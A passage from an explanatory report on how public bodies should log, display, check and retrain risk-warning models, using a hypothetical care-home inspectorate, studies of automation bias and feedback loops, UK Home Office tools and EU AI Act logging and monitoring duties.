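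These are assumptions drawn from earlier research, not measurements. Raji and Liu applied them to the Dane County data to see how a trial's results would change if judges behaved in these ways. They acknowledge that the evidence on limited capacity is mixed, since some researchers have found that overloaded people rely on algorithms more.

The low trust model is still useful for an inspectorate, because it depends on which errors people see. In its simplest form:

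responsiveness = starting level − *a* × share of recommendations seen to be wrong

Suppose an inspector's responsiveness starts at 90% and *a* is 0.5. The care-home model is wrong about 1,020 of 10,000 homes, or 10%. Her responsiveness will settle at about 85% if she sees the results for every home, but will fall to 47% if she sees results only for flagged homes, 86% of which are false alarms.

Successful visits would reduce her responsiveness further. If they prevent 60% of the failures among flagged homes, 94% of the flags will look wrong and her responsiveness will drop to 43%, even though the warnings helped her protect 96 homes. She would take time to reach any of these levels, because each flag takes six months to prove right or wrong. An inspector who treats every open warning as an error would lose trust in the warnings much sooner, as the official did in July when he counted April's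 flag as a false alarm.

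## Returning the record to officials and to the model

In July, the screen for home 4417 listed the earlier flags without their end dates, so the official counted April's warning as a false alarm when it was still open. A good log is of little use to officials who see only a poor summary of it, and it doesn't improve the model until somebody uses the results to correct the model.

### What a repeat warning should show

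Suppose the model flags the home again on 1 October. The official needs to know whether anything has changed, so the screen should start with what is new. It should then show what officials did last time, what they found and how often similar warnings proved correct.

| On screen | Home 4417, flagged on 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Warning | Serious failure by 31 March 2027. Score 0.18 (0.19 in July), threshold 0.05 |
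| New since July | Two complaints about missed medication, on 14 August and 9 September. Deaths in the past six months down from 11 to 7 |
| Unchanged | The other 38 inputs, including no registered manager since December |
| Earlier warnings | January: period over, no serious failure. April: period ended yesterday, outcome not yet checked. July: open until 31 December |
| What we did | Phone call on 6 July. No visit |
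| What we found | Nine of the 11 deaths before July were of residents admitted for end-of-life care (admission records). The owner said a night nurse had started (not checked) |
| Similar warnings | Of 60 homes flagged again after a new complaint, 12 had a serious failure within six months. That is 20%, and the true rate is probably between 12% and 32%. Officials visited 15 of the 60, which may have prevented some failures |

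The score has hardly changed since July because fewer deaths lowered it while the complaints about missed medication raised it. In July the official attributed the warning to residents who had come to the home to die, which doesn't explain missed medication. If the screen showed only the score, he wouldn't see that the reasons for the warning had changed.

The findings line separates what the admission records confirm from what the owner said on the phone. Without that distinction, an unchecked claim could stay on the screen quarter after quarter until everyone took it for fact.

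The last line gives a count and a range because people can mistake a score for a certainty. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the police inspectorate found that some officers had treated facial-recognition probability scores as entirely accurate and made no further inquiries.

The log must record the official's own estimate of the risk first, so the software should hide the score and the track record until he has read about the complaints, the phone call and the findings and entered a figure.

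### Tests of better displays

The evidence that such a screen would improve decisions is mixed. In the West Point experiment, describing a source as well tested influenced the cadets but not the matched civilians. However, Kahn and colleagues report that the description mattered in the full civilian survey of 9,000 adults, so the null result may not hold for the general public. Participants saw only a sentence about testing, and a figure such as "12 of 60" might affect them differently.

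Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested confidence figures in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Participants guessed people's incomes with help from a model, and some saw how confident it was in each prediction. Those who did sensibly relied on the model more when its confidence was high, but their final answers were no more accurate. They had little information that the model lacked, so they could rarely improve on a doubtful prediction. An inspector who has been inside the home may have such information and so might do better.

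Advertising a model's accuracy could also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. This is a reason to show misses as well as successes.

All the West Point participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, and some still gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Answering first therefore isn't enough, though the experiment can't show whether it helps, because nobody saw the advice first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs that made people think before they accepted an AI's advice, one of which asked for their own answer first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with explaining the AI's reasoning alone. Participants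 gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an inspectorate that chose its screen by a satisfaction survey might pick one that does less to prevent reliance on wrong advice.

The best evidence on feedback comes from antibiotic prescribing. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports an 18-month randomised trial in 47 American practices, covering prescriptions for illnesses that antibiotics don't cure. Some clinicians got regular emails on whether they were among the practices' "top performers", meaning those with the fewest needless prescriptions. Their rate of needless prescribing fell by 5.2 percentage points more than the control group's. On-screen suggestions of other treatments had no clear effect.

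Feedback on overrides may not work as well, because an antibiotic for a cold is nearly always a mistake, whereas an inspector who overrides most flags may well be right. Her feedback should therefore compare her overrides with what happened at the homes, not with how often her colleagues override. It might read: "You overrode 40 flags whose period is over. Three of the homes failed. At the average rate for all flagged homes, five or six would have failed." It should also caution that an inspector who overrode flags at random would do at least this well about one time in six.

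### Merging, silencing and escalating repeats

An inspector with hundreds of repeats needs some rules to reduce them, and each rule can hide a real problem.

| Rule | Failure it risks | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Merge warnings about homes with one owner | The inspector reads about the first home and dismisses all four | Give each home its own line and its own decision |
| Silence a repeat when little has changed | Small changes add up unseen | Compare with the data behind the last warning she saw, and end the silence after two quarters |
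| Escalate after a set number of flags | Managers receive a pile of harmless repeats | Escalate when there is new evidence or when nobody has answered a warning |

Suppose the software hides a repeat unless the share of vacant nursing posts has risen by at least five percentage points. If vacancies rise by two points every quarter and the software compares each quarter with the one before, it will hide every repeat. If it compares each quarter with the last warning the inspector saw, it will show her the third repeat, when vacancies have risen by six points.

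An inspector should also be able to silence a warning for a stated reason, such as deaths in end-of-life care. The software would then hide repeats based only on such deaths but still show a warning that follows a complaint about medication. The log should record who silenced the warning and the date the silence ends.

Escalating by the number of flags makes sense only if a third flag is stronger evidence than a first. If the model's mistakes recur at the same homes, a rule that sends every third consecutive flag to a senior manager will send all 1,140, and the manager will be no better able to judge them than the inspector was. A warning that nobody has answered within two weeks is a better reason to escalate, because it shows a fault in the process whether or not the model is right.

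### Written reasons and the Home Office's IPIC tool

The antibiotic trial had a third part, in which software asked clinicians to type a justification for each doubtful prescription, which it added to the patient's record. Needless prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more than in the control group. People evidently avoid choices they have to justify, so an organisation can push its staff towards one option by asking for reasons only when they choose the other.

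The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, required officials to explain why they rejected a recommendation from a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), but not why they accepted one. Officials could also change a rejection for longer than they could change an acceptance. The tool applies rules to immigration records and recommends the next action for officials to consider, in order of priority. Its training materials mention "returns", which include deportations. The campaign group Privacy International obtained those materials after a year of freedom-of-information requests and describes them in *Automating the hostile environment*.

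The *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, sets out the department's defence. The Home Office said that IPIC only makes recommendations, and that the department encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and has no targets for how many they accept. An accepted recommendation has no effect until an official enters the action in a separate system. The department also checks a random sample of data from its rules every year. The regulator accepted this account, but it was ruling only on whether the department could withhold parts of the documents, not on whether IPIC complied with data protection law.

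The rule also has a practical benefit, because a written reason for a rejection helps the people who maintain the tool find what it may have got wrong. But a wrong acceptance is a fault too, and without a reason nobody can tell whether the official checked anything. Encouragement in a manual also doesn't remove the extra work of each rejection. How far this changed decisions is unknown, because Privacy International's evidence concerns only the tool's design. The department could find out by dropping the requirement in a random half of cases.

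Privacy International (2025) complained to the ICO in August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool, which makes recommendations to officials reviewing whether a migrant on bail should keep wearing a GPS tag. Privacy International argues that human review is so weak that some decisions may in effect be automated. It also points out that the department told the ICO that IPIC involves no profiling, but accepted in its own impact assessment that IPIC does involve profiling. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the ICO was investigating and could order the department to stop using personal data in both tools.

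Privacy International had still not heard the outcome when it published its *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging*, in December 2025 or later, but it hoped for news in 2026. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report dated 27 October, still lists IPIC among the tools the Home Office is testing or using.

The care-home inspectorate could avoid the imbalance in two ways. It could ask for reasons for both choices, or ask for them after a random sample of decisions. Suppose inspectors act on 840 flags a quarter and override 300, and a written explanation takes five minutes:

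| Who has to explain | Explanations | Time | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those who override | 300 | 25 hours | Overriding takes more work than accepting |
| Everybody | 1,140 | 95 hours | Busy inspectors paste in stock phrases |
| A random fifth of all decisions | 228 | 19 hours | 912 decisions have no full explanation |

Random sampling takes the least time and favours neither choice, as long as the software asks for an explanation only after the inspector has locked in her decision. Otherwise she could change her decision to avoid having to explain it. Since the log needs some reason for every home, the inspectorate could ask for one line on every decision and a full explanation for a random fifth. Sampling would be wrong for deportation decisions, because each person needs to know the reasons in his own case.

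### A public-health team that gave up on alerts

Better screens and fairer rules may not be enough if there are too many warnings. Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, checks up to five million public-health data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors. When the group used ordinary alerts, which fired if a figure moved too far from its recent average, it got tens of thousands a day, according to Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025) in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*.

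The reviewers stopped using the alerts and went back to looking through the data by hand, guided partly by what they had heard on the news. They missed important events, especially in smaller places. Part of the problem was that when a day's alerts were dull, the reviewers could not tell whether public health was calm or somebody had set the thresholds badly.

The team also tried merging alerts, usually by type of data, and found that this hid important events because nobody could know in advance which grouping would be useful. Merging case alerts with death alerts does not work either, because deaths usually rise later than cases.

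The replacement has no threshold. Software ranks the data by how far each figure is from its expected value, and reviewers start at the top and stop when the remaining items no longer seem worth their time. For each item, they can see a map and the figures for neighbouring and larger areas. They can also filter out data they know is unimportant, such as figures that a supplier has stopped maintaining.

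Joshi and colleagues followed the new system for three months. Reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as they had by hand and about five times as fast as with a bare ranked list. These ratios imply that the ranked list alone made them about 11 times as fast as working by hand, and that the context and filters accounted for the rest of the gain. Reviewers recorded up to 49 events in one session, compared with one or two by hand. They also spent longer on each item as the team improved the screen.

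The improvement is large, but the abstract misleadingly describes it as a gain over "traditional alert-based methods", when the comparison is with the manual searches that reviewers resorted to. The project had only three reviewers, and the people who built the system measured its success. They counted recorded events but did not determine how many real events the reviewers still missed.

A ranking would suit an inspectorate that can visit 700 homes a quarter, because inspectors could start with the homes at highest risk. The ranking would not show whether the 701st home was dangerous, so the inspectorate would still need calibrated probabilities to argue for more staff. A home that ranked near the top every quarter for a harmless reason would also stay there until somebody filtered it out, and that filter would carry the same risks as any other rule that suppresses warnings.

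### Correcting the data and the scores

Inspectors' findings also have to reach somebody who can act on them. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* describes a watchlist system, introduced in October 2024, that left border officers with no working way to report mistakes. The dedicated team that used to correct records immediately could no longer help, but officers still sent it 87 requests in ten days. Officers were also told to leave personal information out of any report, which made it almost impossible to identify the wrong record. The Home Office opened a temporary reporting route in October 2025. By March 2026 officers had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and staff had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. Until a wrong record was removed, it could presumably have delayed the same traveller at every crossing.

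When the data are right but the probabilities are wrong, the remedy is recalibration, which converts old scores into new ones and leaves the model itself alone. In the care-home results, homes with an average score of 0.75 failed 58% of the time, and homes with an average of 0.30 failed 25% of the time. A common correction works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*):

log-odds of new score = *a* + *b* × log-odds of old score

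Analysts choose *a* and *b* so that the new scores match the observed failures. With *a* = −0.49 and *b* = 0.72, a score of 0.75 becomes 0.57, 0.30 becomes 0.25, and 0.15 stays at 0.15, and all three new scores fit the results.

Analysts then have to check the rest of the scale. The formula would raise the average score of the 8,860 unflagged homes from 0.005 to 0.013, which implies about 120 failures instead of the 40 that happened. It would also raise a score of 0.04 to 0.059, and so flag a home where nothing had changed. The inspectorate should apply the correction only to scores above 0.15, or use a more flexible curve, and then test it on a quarter that the analysts did not use to choose *a* and *b*. The inspectorate must also allow for failures that visits prevented.

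Recalibration never reverses the order of two homes. Moving the threshold changes only which homes get a warning, not their scores. Suppose the log shows that 400 homes scored between 0.03 and 0.05 and that 15 of them (3.8%) failed. At the costs used earlier, a £2,000 visit is worthwhile above 4% and a £20 phone call above 2%. The inspectorate should therefore keep the threshold for visits at 0.05 and add a lower one for phone calls. The screen should then show inspectors which homes are on the list only because the threshold moved.

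### Retraining on warnings that officials heeded

Retraining goes further because developers fit a new model, which may rank the homes differently. They pair each saved input snapshot with what happened in the next six months, fit the new model to the older quarters and test it on the newer ones. If inspectors acted on the old model's warnings, retraining can lead the new model to rate the most dangerous homes as safe.

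Suppose the inspectorate has two groups of 100 homes and enough staff to visit only one group. Without visits, 40 homes in group A and 18 in group B would fail. Visiting a group prevents 60% of its failures. The original model correctly flags group A.

| | Failures without any visits | Year 1, group A visited | Year 2, group B visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 16 | 40 |
| Group B | 18 | 18 | 7 |
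| Both groups | 58 | 34 | 47 |

In the year 1 data, the failure rate is 16% in group A and 18% in group B. A model retrained on these data ranks group B higher, so inspectors visit group B in year 2 and 13 more homes fail. If developers then retrain on year 2 alone, the order flips back, and the model appears to have recovered by itself.

Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem for hospitals in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023). They used records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions and assumed that doctors who received a warning could save some patients. They then retrained the models on the resulting outcomes. One round of retraining reduced specificity, the share of survivors who got no warning, by 9% to 39% when they set the threshold to catch the same share of deaths as before. The size of the loss depends on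 how well they assumed the treatment works, and doctors in a real hospital would ignore some of the warnings.

### Warnings that feed the next warning

A model can also become more alarmed because of its own past warnings. Developers may notice that homes with earlier flags fail more often than others and add the number of flags in the past year to the inputs. Suppose each earlier flag adds 0.5 to the log-odds. A home has one bad quarter in January and then recovers:

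| Quarter | Score from the other inputs | Earlier flags | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| April | 0.04 | 1 | 0.06 |
| July | 0.04 | 2 | 0.10 |
| October | 0.04 | 3 | 0.16 |

Without the extra input, the home's score would have dropped below the 0.05 threshold in April and stayed below it. With the input, the score more than doubles between April and October, although the home does not change. The developers estimated the weight of 0.5 using flags from a model that did not use earlier flags as input, so each flag reflected the state of the home. That weight is too high once earlier flags help to produce new ones.

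The same thing can happen when nobody has listed past flags as an input. A visit leaves notes in the file and can prompt relatives to complain. If the model counts notes or complaints, it is partly counting its own warnings.

The GPS tags on migrants may work this way. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, an unpublished policy seems to treat any loss of contact with a tag as a breach of bail, and the review tool uses these breaches to assess compliance. If so, a faulty tag could produce evidence for keeping the person tagged, and no such evidence could arise for someone without a tag.

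Predictive policing is the best-known case. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed software that sends police to the places with the most recorded crime. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the first has 60 past records and the second has 40. If police divide 1,000 patrols in that proportion and one patrol in ten discovers a crime, they will find 60 crimes in the first district and 40 in the second. The new records seem to confirm the old ones, although the difference between the districts comes only from where police patrolled.

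A small real difference between districts makes this worse. Ensign and colleagues proved that if patrols in one district are even slightly more likely to find a crime, their model eventually sends almost every patrol there. Including crimes that residents report weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. Their remedy was to give a discovered crime less weight where police patrol more. In the example, 60 crimes from 600 patrols and 40 from 400 both come to one crime per ten patrols, so the apparent difference disappears. They used a mathematical model and simulations, which show how such a loop would develop but not how often police forces have created one.

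The two kinds of mistake push care-home scores in opposite directions. Training on failures makes flagged homes look safe, because successful visits prevent failures, whereas training on faults that inspectors discover makes those homes look dangerous, because extra visits uncover more faults. An inspectorate that mixed both outcomes under one label could not predict which way its model's scores would shift.

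Officials' opinions can create a loop too. Joshi and colleagues warn that when a team adjusts alerts to match what reviewers expect, the system tends to find only the kinds of problem reviewers already know about. Treating every override as proof of a false alarm would have the same effect. For example, the July override of home 4417 would teach the model to ignore homes with a missing manager, even though the official's reasoning was partly wrong.

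### Safeguards for the next version

The inspectorate should record separately whether the model flagged a home, whether anybody investigated it and what they confirmed. The developers need all three to interpret an outcome:

| Flagged | Investigated | Result | What developers can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No failure | The home got through the period without a visit |
| Yes | Yes | Dangerous conditions, then no failure | The home may have failed without the visit, so "safe" is the wrong label |
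| Yes | Yes | Nothing found, then no failure | The flag was probably wrong, though inspectors miss some problems |
| No | No | No known failure | The home was probably sound, but nobody looked |

Neither a flag nor an official's agreement with it should ever count as an outcome. Developers should leave past flags out of the model's inputs unless a test shows that including them improves its performance on homes where the flags could not have affected the result.

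Such a test needs data that the developers have not used. For repeated warnings, they have to set aside whole homes rather than single scores. Home 4417, for example, had almost the same inputs in April and July, so training a model on the April entry and testing it on the July one would mean testing it on data it had almost already seen. Some of the homes set aside should also come from groups that inspectors visit or skip at random, so that the outcomes anyone can observe do not depend on the model's warnings.

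The drawback is that the sample is small. If the inspectorate sets aside 1,000 homes, about 20 will fail. A model that flags 16 of the 20 has a measured detection rate of 80%, but the true rate could be between about 58% and 92%. Developers will need several quarters of results before they can tell whether a higher detection rate reflects a better model or chance.

Some changes happen without any retraining. The Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (Open Rights Group, 2026) points out that the supplier regularly updates and replaces its models, so the tool's behaviour could shift without the department's knowledge. Changes to the prompt could also alter it, and caseworkers' corrections might influence later prompts. The campaign group does not report a measured shift, but the department could discover one only by looking for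 it.

Checking a new version of the model takes little work. The inspectorate keeps 200 old cases with known outcomes, 100 homes that failed and 100 that did not, and runs them through every new version before officials see its warnings. If the supplier controls the updates, staff run the check every week. If the model is a language model, they first run the old version several times to learn how much its answers normally vary.

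Suppose the old version flags 80 of the failing homes and 10 of the sound ones, and the new version flags 82 and 19. The new version looks slightly better at catching failures, but nationally it would raise false alarms from 980 to about 1,860 and cut precision from 14% to 8%. The inspectorate should keep the old version, or raise the threshold and run the check again. If it adopts the new version, the line about similar warnings on the official's screen should identify the record as the old version's until enough of the new version's own warnings have completed their six months.

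## Legal duties and responsibility for reviewing warnings

An inspectorate may log its model's warnings and test each new version only because one manager insists, and may stop when she leaves. The EU's AI Act will make part of this work compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Act gives some duties to the provider, which supplies the system, and others to the deployer, which uses it. A public body that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

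A public body can also become a provider without building a model. Under the AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an organisation that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties. This could happen to an agency that adapted a general chatbot to write warnings about families. The chatbot's supplier would then have to share its technical documents, describe known failures and allow testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

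The Act's high-risk category covers the uses listed in Annex III and certain products under Annex I, so not every warning model falls within it. A model that scores care homes rather than people, for example, might not have a listed use. A provider whose system does have one can still conclude that it poses no significant risk of harm. According to the recitals of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the provider must then document that assessment and register the system. Suppose, though, that the inspectorate is in an EU country and its model counts as high-risk.

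### What the log has to contain

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The EU AI Act specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the people who verified the results, and the input data for any search that produced a match.

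That list leaves out searches that found no match. If a camera system fails to recognise a wanted man, the log doesn't have to include his image, so nobody can count the miss.

An official's own notes may also fall outside the rules. The duty to keep logs covers logs that the system generates automatically, which may not include the 5% estimate for home 4417 or the reason for the override. The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse overrides and use patterns of disagreement to update the system. This is sensible, provided that developers first check the overrides against what happened.

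### Automation bias in Article 14

Under Article 14, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in the law.

A regulator would struggle to establish whether an official is aware of a bias. Awareness may also not be enough, since wrong advice misled the doctors in Pakistan despite their training. The July amendments also weakened the Act's general training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

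Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite error, dismissing warnings out of habit, but other parts of it could still apply. For example, a regulator could argue that the July screen for home 4417 did not enable the official to interpret the output correctly, because it left out the end dates of earlier warnings.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people at a distance. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second person's agreement is weaker evidence if she knows that the first has confirmed the match, much as a second warning is weaker evidence if it reuses the data behind the first.

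### Monitoring after release

The Act's closest equivalent to a duty to check warnings applies to providers. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, they must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy. They must also declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

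Suppose the supplier of the care-home model declares that it flags 80% of failing homes and 10% of sound ones. The supplier can't tell whether those figures still hold unless it learns which homes failed. This is a good argument that Article 72 requires outcome data. The European Commission's *Recital 155* supports this reading, because it describes the purpose of monitoring as letting providers take account of experience in use and correct problems promptly.

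However, the inspectorate has the information about failures, and the Act does not clearly oblige the inspectorate to collect or share it. Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers". Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must monitor the system's operation on the basis of its instructions and inform the provider where relevant. The inspectorate must therefore check each warning after six months if the instructions say so, but if they mention only crashes and missing data, it could arguably comply for years without finding out whether any warning was right.

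The inspectorate can close this gap before it buys the model by requiring the supplier to include outcome checks in the instructions and by agreeing to send the results back to the supplier. It could also adopt its own rule, as the US National Weather Service did for its forecasts.

Police systems need such a rule more than others because Article 72 does not cover sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement deployers. The supplier of a police risk tool might therefore never learn what happened to the people the tool rated.

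The July amendments to the EU AI Act made it more likely that providers' monitoring plans will leave out outcomes. The European Commission previously had to adopt a binding template for these plans, with a list of required elements that could have included outcomes. It now has to issue guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Providers must still have a plan.

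### When the duties begin

The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the duties on high-risk systems. It gives two reasons, which are that technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up the bodies that will enforce the rules. These are the new dates, from the legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

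| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Logging, oversight and retention duties for uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for systems covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention. It has applied since 2 August 2026 under the general rule in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have been postponed, so it probably has little effect yet.

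The last date in the table matters most to a public body that already has a model. The new duties apply to an older system before August 2030 only if its design changes significantly after the main starting date. Version 3.2 of the care-home model came into use in April 2026. Without a significant design change, it could issue more than 19,000 warnings between July 2026 and July 2030 before the Act requires a log. The rule also gives a body that wants to avoid the duties a reason to keep an outdated model.

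### Why six months is too short

Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for "a period appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. Article 26 does not set a longer minimum for public bodies. Secondary guides are unreliable on these points. Agent Liability EU, for instance, attributes the deployer's retention duty to Article 26(5), which is about monitoring, instead of Article 26(6).

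Six months is too short a retention period for judging repeated warnings. The entry for January's flag on home 4417 would be due for deletion on 1 July, the day the model issued its third flag in a row. April's entry would be due for deletion on 1 October, a day after the warning's period ended and before anyone had checked the outcome. If the inspectorate deleted every entry at six months, it would never build a track record, even if it logged every warning.

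The phrase about intended purpose could require a longer period. A model that predicts failures within six months arguably needs logs that last until staff have checked those failures, including any discovered late. A body that wanted to delete the logs sooner could reply that the model's purpose is to choose which homes to inspect, a choice made within days. The first reading fits the Act better because, under Article 12, the logs should support monitoring after release, which requires keeping them until the outcome is known.

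Some systems need much longer. Wisconsin's dropout model scores children in middle school, and nobody knows whether they graduate on time until at least four years later. Some of the killings in Spain happened more than a year after the police first assessed the woman's risk.

The Act already requires providers to keep other records, including technical documentation and quality-management records, for ten years after they put a system on the market. An auditor in the ninth year could therefore read how the developers built and tested the model, but might find no record of any warning it issued.

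The words "under their control" cause a further problem when the supplier runs the model on its own computers, because the supplier may then hold the only copy of the log and could lawfully delete it after six months. The contract should therefore give the public body a copy of each log entry when the system creates it.

### Keeping results without keeping files on people

Longer retention means keeping more information about residents, families or suspects. The AI Act leaves data-protection law in force, so its logging rules are no excuse for keeping personal files indefinitely. An inspectorate can reduce the conflict by dividing its records according to what staff will need later:

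| Record | Contents | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Full entry | Inputs, documents, the official's reasons | After the second outcome check and any complaint or court case |
| Scored row | Code for the home, model version, score, flag, share of inputs that changed, action, outcome | When the results no longer help to judge a version in use |
| Totals | Counts of flags and failures | Never, if the groups are large enough to hide individuals |

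Staff can calculate precision, detection, calibration and the Brier score from the scored rows alone. Each home needs the same code every quarter, or staff can't tell that a warning is a repeat. The list linking codes to names should be kept in a separate store with fewer users. Removing names does not make the rows anonymous. In a child-protection system, for example, a row about a family with seven children in a small town could still identify them.

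Staff can calculate the likelihood ratio of a second flag, which measures how much the repeat adds, from four totals: how many failing and how many sound homes the model flagged in April, and how many of each it flagged again in July. But they have to choose which groups to compare before they delete the rows, because they can't tell from those four totals whether repeats based on new complaints were more reliable than the others.

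Full entries are still useful for testing new versions of the model, but the inspectorate doesn't need all of them. After the second outcome check, it could keep the entries for all 200 homes that failed and a random 5% of the 9,800 that did not, leaving 690 entries instead of 10,000. About 49 of the 490 sound homes in the sample would have had a flag. Each represents 20 homes, so the inspectorate would estimate about 980 false alarms and a precision of 14%. Depending on the sample, that estimate could fall anywhere between about 11% and 18%, which is precise enough for a first test of a new version.

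A child-protection agency that did the same would delete the full files of 19 in every 20 families whose children came to no known harm. It should choose the sample once and keep the same families each quarter. If it drew a new 5% sample each quarter, only one such family in 400 would be sampled in both of any two given quarters, so the agency would lose most of its repeated warnings.

An agency can't find out whether its warnings are wrong more often for one ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. The July amendments allow deployers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, but don't require them to do so. Deployers that do so must show that other data, including anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention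 period ends, whichever comes first.

### Who should review the warnings

Several groups could review the inspectorate's warnings, and each has a different weakness:

| Reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who receive the warnings | They know the homes | They would be judging their own decisions |
| Analyst inside the inspectorate | Can use the full log every quarter | Reports to the managers who chose the model |
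| Supplier | Knows the model best | May lose the contract if the results are poor |
| Public auditor | Independent, with power to demand records | Usually comes years later |
| Outside researchers | Have no job or contract at stake | May not get the data |

The organisation that a warning concerns is the worst choice to review it, although it often has the best information. The Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, for example, repeatedly explained away its mortality alerts. A care home's explanation for its flags belongs in the log, but someone outside the home should check it.

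An inside analyst is the best person to do the regular scoring because nobody else can do it every quarter. But she may not notice a flaw in a method that her colleagues have used for years. Outside reviewers pointed out the National Weather Service's mismatched definitions of lead time and the gaps in Chicago's gunshot records.

An outside reviewer without data can do much less, and officials can easily dismiss the reviewer's findings, as they did with Eticas's audit of VioGén. A public body that wants people to believe its results should therefore give an outside reviewer access to the scored rows before any dispute begins.

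An auditor can recheck a random sample of the analyst's work instead of all of it. With a sample of 50 outcomes, the chance of finding at least one mistake is more than 99% if the analyst scored 10% of outcomes wrongly, and 64% if she scored 2% wrongly. The auditor should draw some of the 50 from unflagged homes, because an analyst who wanted the model to look good could most easily do so by overlooking problems it missed.

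Someone also needs the authority to act on the results. The Act requires deployers to give the people who oversee a high-risk system the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Before first using such a system, public bodies must assess how it is likely to affect fundamental rights and describe their arrangements for oversight, internal governance and complaints. An inspectorate could use this assessment to name the analyst who scores the warnings, the manager who can change the threshold or switch the model off, and the date of each review. The inspectorate must send the assessment's results to the national authority that supervises AI systems, which could later ask whether the reviews took place.

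National bodies that enforce rights such as non-discrimination can also obtain records through the supervising authority, which can request them from the inspectorate. If nobody checked the outcomes, there would be no record of such checks to obtain, and these bodies would have to investigate the failures themselves.

Supervision will be more complicated for warnings written by language models. The European Commission's AI Office will generally supervise a company that makes both the model and the system built on it, while a national authority will normally continue to supervise the public body that uses the system. One office could therefore have the supplier's test results while another has the records of what happened at the homes. The AI Office can order a company it supervises to keep data needed for an investigation, but it must do this before the company deletes the data.

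### Why officials may avoid keeping a record

Acting on a warning immediately takes up an inspector's time. If she visits a home after one flag, there is an 86% chance that the home is sound and she has lost a day. If she ignores the flag, there is a 14% chance that the home will fail, but people may blame its owner, its staff or bad luck rather than her.

If, without a log, somebody connects a failure to an ignored warning one time in five, her chance of being blamed for ignoring the flag is about 3%. With a complete log, somebody would make the connection every time, and her chance of blame would rise to 14%. She therefore has a reason to oppose the log even if she does her job well. Once the log exists, she also has a reason to visit every flagged home, even where a repeated warning adds no information, because a manager can more easily excuse a wasted visit than a missed failure.

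Managers who use a log only to look for ignored warnings can therefore replace one error with the other. They should review visits that found nothing as well as overrides that turned out badly, and judge each decision on the information the inspector had at the time. They should also look at her whole record. If an inspector correctly puts the chance of failure at 5% for each of 40 homes and visits none of them, she should expect two to fail, and those two failures do not show that she was careless.

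Lawyers may worry more about disclosure. If a resident dies of neglect, the family's lawyer could obtain the log and show that the model had flagged the home three times. Without a log, the inspectorate could more easily claim that nobody had warned it. But the inspectorate could also use the log to show that most flags are false alarms, how many visits inspectors had time for, and why the official phoned instead of visiting. Without that record, it may have no evidence that the official acted reasonably.

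Withholding results may not keep them secret. Reporters found many of the VioGén ratings that the Spanish ministry would not release, and without context these looked damning. If the ministry had published how many women received each rating and how many of them were attacked again, readers could have judged the system on more than its worst cases.

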